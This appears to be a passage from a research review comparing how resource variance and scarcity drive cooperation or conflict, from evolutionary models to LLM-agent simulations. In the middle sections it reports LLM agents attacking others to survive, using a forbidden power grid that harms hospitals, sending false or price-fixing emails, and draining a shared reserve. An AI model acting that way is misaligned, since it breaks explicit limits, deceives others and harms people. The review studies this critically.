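Inaba and Akiyama (2024), in *Environmental variability promotes the evolution of cooperation among geographically dispersed groups*, had already compared two kinds of instability in a simpler model of 100 groups in fixed places around a circle. The group at the richest place receives 1 unit, and the supply falls by 0.02 with each step away. A group that falls below a threshold, normally 0.5, copies a group that is likely to be richer, drops all its partners and finds new ones.

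In one version, the richest place moved but the total supply stayed the same. Cooperation didn't evolve when that place was fixed, but reached about 10 percent when the place could shift by one position per generation. Larger shifts raised cooperation further only if joint projects returned at least 1.8 times what the groups put in. In the other version, the richest place stayed fixed and the threshold rose and fell for everyone, as in a region-wide drought. Cooperation then peaked at about 30 percent, well below what it could reach with large local shifts. When both kinds of change were combined, strong swings in the threshold cancelled most of the benefit of local shifts.

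Local shifts helped cooperation because a poor group that had just started cooperating might suddenly become rich, leading others to copy it. Successful cooperators also attracted more partners, which helped cooperation last. A general shortage destroyed these networks of partners by forcing almost every group to drop its partners at once. Shared shocks also weaken the case for pooling resources, but that is a separate effect, because these groups weren't insuring one another.

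This model also qualifies the claim that cooperation needs mobility. Its groups never moved, but they could replace their partners. Moving and replacing partners both let an agent get away from bad neighbours, whereas agents in the 2025 model that could barely move were stuck with whoever was nearby.

### Swings around a fixed average

Other simulations keep average conditions the same but make conditions vary more around that average. *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* (Andras, Lazarus and Roberts, 2007) simulates agents that die if they lack the resources they need to live. The agents played a game that set the average amount each received, and the actual amount varied randomly around that average. Cooperation was higher in the more variable environments. Andras and colleagues suggest that cooperation works like insurance, but they had no mathematical explanation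 for the result. They also measured cooperation only in populations that survived, so some of the increase could be because uncooperative populations died out.

In *Environmental stochasticity, resource heterogeneity, and the evolution of cooperation*, Lynch, Starkey and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for rainfall. In their simulation, cooperation was most likely when rain was unpredictable and resources were patchy and far apart. Agents that didn't cooperate quickly used up the resources around them.

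Variance can also favour cooperation by making life harsher. In a model by Kim, Son and Park (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, an agent with payoff p on a site of quality A dies with probability

1/(1 + Ae^p)

when the model selects its site. For an agent with a payoff of 0, a steady quality of 1 gives a death probability of 0.5. If the quality is instead 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.40, which average 0.53. A steady quality of about 0.875 would have the same effect. Bad periods raise the death rate by more than good periods lower it, so the swings act like a poorer environment.

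Deaths leave empty sites, which separate cooperators from defectors and give the faster-growing cooperators room to spread. Larger swings widened the range of conditions under which cooperators won, but also the range under which populations died out. An experimenter who saw only the rise in cooperation might attribute it to unpredictability, but a steady reduction in quality could have produced much the same result.

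Permanent differences between sites had almost no effect in this model when Kim and colleagues placed good and bad sites at random. But the arrangement of sites can matter. *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee, 2026) varied the benefit a cooperator provides at each site while keeping the average fixed. Compared with a uniform landscape, grouping the rich sites together raised a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population by 4 to 8 percent, while alternating rich and poor sites in a checkerboard pattern lowered it by about 5 percent.

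### Noise that helps the rarer strategy

Variance can also change which strategies spread, even if it makes no one poorer. Suppose 10 percent of a population cooperates, and agents choose whom to copy in proportion to success. If luck makes cooperators twice as successful as defectors, they make up 18 percent of those copied. If it makes them half as successful, they make up 5 percent. The average is almost 12 percent, so a rare strategy gains more from good luck than it loses from bad. If 90 percent cooperated, defectors would have the same advantage.

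Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, derive the general rule for payoffs that vary randomly for everyone at once. If x is the share of cooperators, it changes at a rate proportional to

x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²]

Here π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the noise affects each. The last term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority. With enough noise, cooperators could survive alongside defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma that defectors would otherwise take over. Noise that affected all payoffs equally made no difference. The result also depends on how agents imitate, because noise had no effect when each agent decided whether to copy by comparing itself with just one other.

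*Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (Chen, Guan and Wu, 2026) applies the same rule to a shared resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. Defectors do better when the resource is abundant, and cooperators do better when it is nearly exhausted. Without noise, the population and the resource can swing between extremes indefinitely. These swings died down when the amount of the resource that agents could use fluctuated randomly, even though the fluctuations averaged zero.

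The noise made a mixed population stable but did not make it more cooperative. The share of cooperators at the balance point depends only on how quickly they restore the resource relative to how quickly defectors deplete it. In the example where the swings would otherwise grow towards the extremes, the random fluctuations had to be very large to stabilise the population, with a standard deviation of about 0.68 on a scale where the resource runs from 0 to 1.

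Whether randomness helps cooperation depends on the game. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) find in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* that switching between games favours cooperation when one player gives up some of its own payoff to help another, but not in public goods games.

### Opponents that are hard to predict

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the uncertainty came from other agents. The payoffs never changed, and there was no food supply to vary. Their finding that unpredictable environments lead to defection therefore only seems to contradict the results above.

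The 1,024 agents played repeatedly with their neighbours. Each agent had genes that set its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. At every update, a small fraction of agents died and the offspring of successful agents replaced them. Some of the offspring's genes mutated to random values.

When 1 percent of agents died per update and each gene had a 1 percent chance of mutating, the typical evolved agent cooperated 99 percent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, but only 23 percent of the time after an opponent had exploited it. With a 5 percent mutation rate, it cooperated only 46 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, and defection dominated. The population switched from cooperation to defection at a mutation rate of around 2.5 percent. Faster turnover of agents had a similar effect, because partners had less time together.

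Iliopoulos and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on whether agents can rely on meeting the strategies they have adapted to. A high mutation rate makes opponents unpredictable, but it also makes reliable cooperators less cooperative on average, because a mutated gene has an average value of 0.5. Agents that remembered two rounds instead of one tolerated more mutations per agent, which fits the idea that prediction matters. But they had 21 genes instead of 5, so at the same number of mutations per agent, each gene mutated less than a quarter as often.

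The two lines of work can both be right. The agents in the migration model have no memory, so they lose no knowledge of a partner when they move. Agents that rely on reciprocity might have to start again with strangers if they follow food to a new place. Moving food might then break up both groups of defectors and established partnerships.

### What could carry over to trained agents

The migration result depends heavily on the rule that a defector stops changing once it reaches its threshold, so only a disturbance can dislodge it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such rule, and a trained agent keeps adjusting its policy even when it is doing well. Trained agents could still settle into defection if no single agent gained by changing, as Barfuss and Mann's learners sometimes did, and moving the food might then help. But they wouldn't escape by imitation unless the training method copied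 successful agents.

The migration model uses fixed strategies, so it also leaves out the possibility that a trained agent could learn to cooperate on poor cells and defect on rich ones. Moving the food would then change the agent's behaviour without changing its policy. An agent with memory could also learn where food tends to go and occupy the next site early. Agents in the model respond only to current conditions, so food that followed a regular route might affect them in much the same way as food that moved at random, and the model therefore provides little evidence about the effects of unpredictability itself.

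Swings will make an environment harsher wherever bad periods kill more agents than good periods save, however the survivors acquired their behaviour, so this part of the finding by Kim and colleagues should carry over more easily. Whether harshness then leads to cooperation depends on what agents can do about it.

None of these agents can attack. A defector in the migration model can exploit a neighbour and keep others out of its cell, but it can't drive anyone away. For Turkana herders, by contrast, following the pasture meant moving towards hostile neighbours. Learners that could follow moving food and remove rivals might form cooperative groups, or they might fight at each new site.

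## Language-model agents under shortage and disruption

The agents in Gathering attacked more when apples were scarce because attacks had earned them apples. Agents built on large language models usually act through prompts, without any training in the environment. Their behaviour in a shortage therefore depends on their earlier training and on how the prompt describes the shortage. Companies replace their models every few months, so a change in one model's behaviour between two conditions is more informative than its rate of attack in either.

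### Attacks on a grid without food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a version of Sugarscape, an older simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step when it stands still and 2 when it moves, and it dies when its energy runs out. It can collect food that provides 50 units, reproduce, give energy away, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt lists these options but doesn't include an instruction to survive.

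In the extreme shortage test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers also ran a version in which they told the agent, in one extra sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Version | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in a "game" | Shared in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
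| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | Apr 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Apr 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(One passage of the paper reverses the two attack rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but another agrees with the table.)

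The reported averages and spreads imply only six trials per entry, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when told it was in a game. If the sentence about the game had no effect, a difference that large would still occur about 8 percent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because GPT-4o attacked when the danger seemed real. GPT-4o may instead have learned from human text that desperate people fight and that players of a game need not. The food supply was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

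The two-agent test also can't show that shortage caused the attacks, because no pair of agents had plenty of food. Supply stayed at zero throughout, so neither its average nor its variance changed. In a longer simulation where food grew back, GPT-4o agents often shared and occasionally attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked too, so these models can attack without extreme shortage.

Attacking gained the agents little, although one wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps on its starting energy, and taking its neighbour's energy extends that to at most about 40. No food arrived, so an attacker could not survive beyond that.

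### Harm to people at three levels of supply

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied the supply of power. Four copies of a model each need 12.5 units to survive for 13 turns. They can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery or take 10 units from a city grid. They are told in the prompt that the grid powers hospitals and homes, and that using it is forbidden because it harms people.

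With a high supply, each agent starts with 30 units and the battery holds another 30. With a medium supply, both figures are 15, and with a low supply, both are 10. An agent needs extra power only when supply is low. Each agent is then 2.5 units short, and the battery holds exactly enough for all four.

The table gives the average number of times the four agents used the grid, over ten runs, and the share of agents that survived when supply was low.

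| Model | Released | High supply | Medium supply | Low supply | Survived, low supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb 2025 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Sep 2024 | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | Jan 2025 | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
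| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Mistral Nemo | Jul 2024 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sep 2024 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | Oct 2024 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Mohammadi and Yavari report that five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly with supply. These were the first four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which still used the grid less than once a run. Behaviour differed much more between models than between levels of supply.

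The agents' need for power explains little of the harm. With a high supply, four Gemini 2.0 Flash agents took about 247 units from the grid, although together they needed 50 and already had 120. When supply fell, most of the increase in their grid use came between the high and medium levels, where no agent needed more power. A message telling any agent with less than 5 units that it is in a personal crisis may have contributed. An agent that starts with 15 units and takes nothing will see this message near the end, even though it will survive.

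The extra power did not protect the agents from anything, so collecting it only resembles hoarding. Because power drained at a fixed rate and no agent could steal it, each agent could calculate exactly how much it would need. The agents may have taken the prompt's instruction to survive as a reason to collect as much as possible.

Claude 3.5 Haiku agents hardly ever used the grid, but they still harmed one another. When supply was low, fewer than half of them survived, although equal draws from the battery would have saved them all. The reported totals imply that these agents emptied the battery, so some must have taken more than their share, a kind of conflict that a count of grid use does not measure.

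In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, the prompt affected grid use more than the supply did. They added a few sentences telling agents that they feel guilty after using the grid and satisfied after giving or receiving power. With a low supply, these sentences cut grid use by Gemini 2.0 Flash from 36.0 to 8.5 times a run, while raising the supply from low to high cut it only to 24.7. Nothing about the supply was random, so the experiment tested the effect of the starting stock but not of variance.

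### Half as many jobs

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, July 2026), agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions. Each day, an agent can attempt one question worth 200, 500 or 800 units, donate energy or do nothing. Every word it writes uses energy, and larger models use more. An agent with no energy left shuts down until another agent donates some.

The five agents ran on the small models Gemma 4 E4B, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. To create scarcity, the researchers cut the number of questions from 12 a day to 6, keeping the three question values equally common. The shortage was mild because five agents can attempt at most five questions a day. If they answer the five most valuable ones correctly, they earn 3,700 units a day when there are 12 questions and 2,800 when there are 6, a fall of 24 percent.

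Scarcity had mixed effects. When the prompt told agents to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days at either level of supply. Qwen3 8B lasted an average of 9.2 days under scarcity, down from 14.0 with 12 questions, but Qwen3.5 9B lasted 7.2 days, up from 5.2. When the prompt told agents to maximise the group's energy, two of the small models earned more for each unit they spent under scarcity. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list made it easier to find a good question. With only five runs per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance.

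Sharing depended mostly on the goal in the prompt. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, whether there were 12 questions or 6. When told to help the group, Gemma 4 agents donated in 29 percent of their actions with 12 questions and 24 percent with 6, while Qwen3.5 4B agents donated in 9 percent with 12 questions and 13 percent with 6.

A separate experiment let agents spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3 8B did this, four times, and only when told to maximise its own energy. Agents had this option only with 12 questions, so the experiment didn't test whether scarcity encourages sabotage. Scarcity here meant a lower average supply, and the number of questions never varied from day to day.

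### Low stock and misleading emails

A shortage can also lead agents to deceive one another. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (August 2026) studied a simulated market in which agents, typically four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents set prices, order stock from suppliers, trade with one another and send emails. The study covers 2,583 emails from 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

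Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each email for false claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices, and a program compared factual claims with the simulation's records. Together they flagged 12.6 percent of the emails, about two thirds of those for false claims.

An email was more likely to be flagged when its sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run, with an odds ratio of 1.58, which would raise a 12 percent chance of being flagged to about 18 percent. But the result depends on the judge. The odds ratio was 1.36 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and 1.31 with GPT-5.6 Terra, and neither was clearly different from 1. For the core set of emails on which all three judges agreed, it was only 1.10, which would raise a 12 percent chance to 13 percent. The association was significant again when the analysis counted emails that at least two judges flagged.

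Even a firm association wouldn't show that low stock caused the misleading emails. The researchers didn't set the agents' stock levels, and an agent could run low because it had lost track of its orders, which could also lead it to make false claims. Comparing each agent with itself gave an odds ratio of 1.51, so the association doesn't come only from some agents being both poorly stocked and dishonest. But an agent may be more confused at some times than at others, which could still explain both the low stock and the false claims.

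The false claims suggest confusion. Most were about past payments or deliveries between agents. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73 percent of these cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. The reasoning summaries available to Li and colleagues confirmed an intention to mislead in only 15 percent of flagged emails, mostly those about price-fixing, though a summary may not always show intentions.

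Falling income was not clearly associated with flagged emails, but the researchers could measure it for only 196 of them. The strongest predictor was having recently received a flagged email from the same agent, with an odds ratio of 1.65. The study measured low stock as it occurred and did not manipulate the average supply or its variance.

### A reserve that runs dry

Agents may also damage a shared supply by continuing to use it as usual. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in July with GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). Four copies of a model each play a household that produces solar power by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. Each household's own surplus covers 7.25 kWh of that, so the four together need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve.

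The reserve regrows like a fish stock, fastest when it is half full. The researchers changed only how fast it regrows. The table shows the "reserve gap", which is how far below half full the reserve was on average. It is 0 if the reserve never closed below half full and 1 if it was always empty.

| Fastest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
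| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow by 11 kWh, but drained it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, they effectively emptied it at some point in 29 of 30 runs, and most of the lost service came in the second half of the run. Because the same prompt produced no depletion when regrowth was fast, these results are much better evidence for an effect of scarcity than the two-agent attack test is.

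In the scarcest condition, demand exceeded the reserve's fastest regrowth by 1.83 kWh, or 0.46 kWh per household. The agents could have avoided the collapse if each had used about 5 percent less power at night, though the cut would have to be slightly larger to account for battery wear. Their prompt included an instruction to keep their own power running for as long as the simulation lasted, and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity. They could not talk to one another.

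The models' failure is overuse rather than hoarding, because an agent could request no more than it needed that night. To compare this overuse with impatience, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely self-interested households would act with different discount factors. With a factor of 0.95, the households preserved the reserve in every condition, but with 0.90 they drained it under scarcity much as the models did. More reasoning before each decision reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 in the scarcest condition but didn't help the other two models.

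The experiment lowered the average supply but included no random variation. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments take more from a shared resource when they are unsure of its size. Random regrowth might therefore have made the models' overuse worse.

### Voting on whom to expel

Many experiments on shared stocks use GovSim, a simulated fishery from 2024. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. Each round they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. From a full lake, the agents can catch a total of 50 units every round, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100. If they catch 80, the remaining 20 grow back only to 40.

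In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026), the agents could write laws for the lake as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, redistribute fish or expel an agent. Each agent needed 7 units a round. An agent that caught less had to use its savings, and it left the game permanently if its savings ran out.

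Rehm used three versions of the lake. In the first, capacity stayed at 100, so the lake could supply 50 units a round to a group that needed 35. In the second, capacity fell to 65. In the third, it fell to 56, so a full lake could supply only 28 units, enough for four agents. Eight models played each version five times: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral's Small 4 and Large 3.

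Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled someone. In the rich lake, the power to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 percent, although this could be chance given the number of comparisons. In the poorest lake, groups with laws succeeded once in 40 runs, and groups without laws never did.

The agents often proposed laws to expel members but almost never passed them. Before each vote, a test run showed what the law would do. Laws that named someone to expel in the test run made up 17 percent of all proposals, but only 1.6 percent of those laws passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. Many would have expelled more agents than may have been necessary. In the poorest lake, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled two or more agents at once, although the lake could feed four agents if the group kept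 it well stocked.

In a more controlled experiment, Rehm gave all eight models the same law and changed only when it would expel someone. The law won 8 percent of votes when the test run identified who would be expelled, and 55 percent when the expulsion would come in a later round and the test run showed no one leaving. Two thirds of the voters shown the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

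This test also provides some of the best evidence that scarcity makes models more willing to exclude a rival. Rehm compared the delayed expulsion with a matching law that raised the same agent's catch limit. In the rich lake, the expulsion received 23 percentage points less support than the higher limit. The difference fell to 5 points in the second lake and disappeared in the poorest one.

Scarcity also made agents more willing to accept their own expulsion, but the wording again had a larger effect. On a similar ballot with no extra advice, agents accepted expulsion 4 percent of the time in the rich lake and 34 percent in the poorest. In the poorest lake, adding a sentence about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91 percent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent.

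When groups in the poorest lake started with a common fund of 100 units, they almost stopped proposing expulsions, and their success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. The fund could have covered the final shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted, but the agents first had to pass a law to share it out. This fits the idea that people with stored food have less reason to fight, although the agents were facing a present shortage, not insuring against a future one. Average supply differed between the three versions of the lake, but capacity fell along a set path, without random swings.

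### Fish that grow back at random

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, April 2026), the fish in a GovSim lake multiply by a random factor each round, with every value between 1 and 3 equally likely. The average factor is 2, as in the original game.

The researchers tested whether leaders help by running groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with no leader, a fixed leader or an elected one. A leader proposed a policy for each round but couldn't enforce it. Groups with elected leaders sustained the lake's fishery more than twice as long as leaderless groups and caught 55 percent more fish.

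All these groups faced the same random regrowth, so the comparison shows the effect of leadership, not of variance. Groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents without a leader, instructed to be truthful, caught all the fish in the first round of every run, before the lake had regrown, so swings in regrowth can't have affected them. Variance could have contributed only if the agents expected it, and they might have emptied a stable lake just as quickly.

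Comparing these groups with groups in the original GovSim wouldn't isolate the effect of variance either, even if everything else were equal. The lake can't hold more than 100 units, so this cap can cut off some of the gain from a good round but doesn't reduce the loss from a bad one. The table shows the stock at the start of the next round.

| Fish left after the catch | Next stock if the factor is always 2 | Average next stock if it varies from 1 to 3 |
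|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 80 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 87.5 |
| 70 | 100 | 96.8 |

A group that leaves 50 units therefore loses an eighth of its next stock, on average, to the random factor. The average fish supply is lower even though the factor's average is unchanged, so a fair comparison would need a stable lake with a slightly lower factor.

Random regrowth also makes it dangerous to catch the same amount every round. Suppose eight agents catch 6.25 units each, or 50 in total, which a stable lake can support forever. If the growth factor is 1.4 in one round, the 50 units they leave become 70. Another catch of 50 leaves 20, which at the average factor of 2 grow back only to 40, less than the next catch. The group has to cut its catch after a bad round or it will empty the lake. Agents that don't cut back would appear greedier under variable supply, even though they are trying to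 catch the same amount as before.

### Why orders swing more than demand

In a supply chain, agents can turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a week and aims to keep two weeks' sales in stock. It expects next week's sales to equal this week's. When sales rise to 12, it orders 16 units, 12 to replace what it sold and 4 to raise its stock from 20 to 24. A wholesaler that follows the same rule sees its own sales rise from 10 to 16, so it orders 28 units, 16 to replace what it sold and 12 to raise its stock from 20 to 32.

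| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An increase of 2 units in the shop has become an increase of 18 at the factory, followed by a sharp fall. This is known as the bullwhip effect. To see how strong it is when demand varies at random, write dₜ for sales in week t. The shop orders

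dₜ + 2(dₜ − dₜ₋₁) = 3dₜ − 2dₜ₋₁

If sales in different weeks are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the orders is 9σ² + 4σ² = 13σ². The orders have the same average as the sales, so the shop's rule produces a mean-preserving spread, which makes demand on the factory less stable. If the factory can't produce enough at the peaks, the chain will have shortages even if its average capacity is ample.

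The shop in this example is mistaking a random change in sales for a lasting one, not hoarding. If it based its forecast on the average of the last ten weeks, the variance of its orders would be only 1.48σ². Poor record-keeping can also inflate orders. If a shop is 10 units short, deliveries take three weeks, and it forgets what is already on the way, it will order 10 more units each week and end up with 30. Language-model agents could easily make this mistake, given how often Li and colleagues found them making false claims about their own past payments.

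Over-ordering becomes a form of conflict when a supplier rations its goods. Suppose two shops need 10 units each, but the factory has only 12 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 10, each gets 6. If one orders 20, it gets 8 and the other gets 4. If both order 20, each gets 6 again, and the factory's managers now believe that demand has doubled. A shop can therefore take units from its rival by exaggerating its needs, as long as it doesn't have to pay for goods that never arrive. The energy reserve used the same rationing rule, but its agents couldn't exaggerate because the simulation limited their requests to what they needed.

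To tell hoarding from poor forecasting, an experimenter could give the agents an accurate sales forecast and a list of orders already on the way, while leaving deliveries uncertain. Any over-ordering that stopped after this change would have come from bad forecasts or bad records. The experimenter could then guarantee deliveries. If the remaining excess disappeared, the agents would have been protecting themselves against a shortage or competing for rationed goods.

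A disruption such as a factory fire changes the average supply as well as the variance. A factory that normally ships 100 units a week but stops for 4 weeks out of 20 ships 80 a week on average, with a variance of 1,600. If agents order more than they do in a run without a fire, they may be reacting to the lower average, so a factory that always ships 80 a week would be a better comparison.

The timing of the extra orders would also help show why agents place them. Agents that order more only after the fire are responding to a present shortage. Agents that know a fire is possible and order more even in runs without one are insuring against a future shortage, as the Embers believed people do against droughts. A mention of a fire in the prompt may be enough to make a language model behave this way, even if it has never experienced one.

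## Testing variance and scarcity separately in training

A search of preprints found no learning experiment that changes a resource's variance, keeps its average fixed and lets agents attack or hoard. One may exist in work available only in journals, which the search did not cover.

Some experiments come close to testing variance and scarcity separately. In Survivor, a game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), agents earn 5 points for eating food and lose a little for killing one another. About 225 agents learned to gather food and leave each other alone. When there were 630, those near the food rushed to it while those further away attacked. The larger group had less food per agent and was more crowded, but the experiment did not change how much the supply varied. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement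 learning agents* (2026), plants grow in summer and die at the start of winter, so the supply varies on a schedule that agents could learn. However, the paper studies how farming begins, not how conflict does.

The missing experiment needs only small changes to Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can remove each other with a beam.

### Six versions of one game

Leibo and colleagues made each apple return a fixed time after an agent picked it, so the supply depended partly on how fast the agents picked. In a test of variance, apples should arrive on a schedule the agents can't affect. Suppose an episode has 20 periods of 50 steps. Apples appear at even intervals within a period, and any left when the period ends vanish. An agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, or 25 a period.

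Two average supply levels and three supply patterns give six versions of the game. The last column shows the net gain in apples from one attack, assuming the attacker picks no apples for 8 steps and then removes the rival for 25 steps.

| Average supply | Pattern | Apples per period | Net gain from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Steady | 40 | −0.7 |
| High | Alternating | 50, 30, 50, 30 and so on | −4.0 in rich periods, 2.6 in poor ones |
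| High | Coin-toss | 50 or 30 | −4.0 in rich periods, 2.6 in poor ones |
| Low | Steady | 20 | 3.4 |
| Low | Alternating | 30, 10, 30, 10 and so on | 2.6 in rich periods, 1.7 in poor ones |
| Low | Coin-toss | 30 or 10 | 2.6 in rich periods, 1.7 in poor ones |

In the first row, for example, an agent picks 20 apples a period with a rival and 25 without one. It gains 2.5 apples by removing the rival for half a period, but loses 3.2 by attacking.

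An agent that only wants apples and can see how many there are should therefore never attack when supply is high and steady, but should attack during poor periods when supply is variable with the same high average. An experiment would show that variance increased aggression, even though the agents were only responding to the current supply. Agents that couldn't tell a rich period from a poor one would lose an average of 0.7 apples by attacking, the same as with the steady supply. When average supply is low, attacking gains apples on average in every version, so scarcity alone should cause attacks.

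The gains are the same for the alternating and coin-toss patterns, so any difference in aggression between those two must come from something else. Unpredictability is the obvious explanation, but consecutive poor periods could also explain it, since they are common with a coin toss and never occur in the alternating pattern. A cleaner comparison would give two groups of agents the same coin-toss sequences. One group would see a light that shows whether the next period will be rich or poor, and the other would see a light that flashes at random. Both groups would get the same apples and differ only in their ability to forecast.

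The experimenter also needs many separate training runs, because learners in the same environment can develop very different habits. In four of the five trials in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents formed pairs that exchanged resources. In the fifth, one agent learned to drop some of its surplus food, which lured a third agent away from its trading partner. An experiment with five runs has a one-in-three chance of missing a behaviour that appears in a fifth of runs. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1 percent, so the six versions would need 120 runs in all.

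### Shocks that strike many apples at once

Making each apple reappear at random might seem an easy way to create an unstable supply. But if the apples are independent of each other, most of the randomness averages out. Suppose that the map has 80 sites and each yields an apple in a given period with probability one half. The average is 40 apples, as in the high-supply versions. If σ² is the variance at one site, n is the number of sites and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total is

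nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here σ² is 0.25. If the sites are independent, ρ is 0 and the total has a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 apples. Only about 2 percent of periods would yield 30 apples or fewer, compared with half in the coin-toss version. A comparison between fixed and random respawn times could therefore find no effect only because the total hardly varied.

But a correlation of only 0.05 between the sites raises the variance to about 100, the same as in the coin-toss version. So the random element should act on many sites together, as a drought does. Independent randomness can still matter to an agent that reaches only a few sites. If an agent can reach 8 of the 80, the standard deviation of its supply is 35 percent of the average, compared with 11 percent for the whole map. The experimenter should therefore measure variance over the area that an agent can use.

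The average also needs checking. Doubling the swing in the high-supply version gives 60 or 20 apples per period, which still averages 40. But two agents can pick at most 50 per period, so they eat 50 or 20, an average of 35. The fair comparison would therefore be with a steady supply of 35.

To find the usable supply, the experimenter could first train agents in every version with the beam disabled and count the apples they eat. If the averages differ between versions, the experimenter would need to adjust the schedules before enabling the beam. The count has to be done while the agents can't fight, because fighting changes how many apples they eat.

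### Storage, hunger and sharing

The six basic versions leave out most of the conditions that matter in the formal models. The experimenter could add five of them: storage, a survival threshold, local or shared shocks, advance warning, and a way to make promises of help binding. With two settings for each, testing every combination would take 192 versions, or 3,840 runs at 20 runs per version. Adding one condition at a time to the basic six would take 36 versions and 720 runs, but it would miss how the added conditions affect each other. For example, a warning is worth more to an agent that can save apples.

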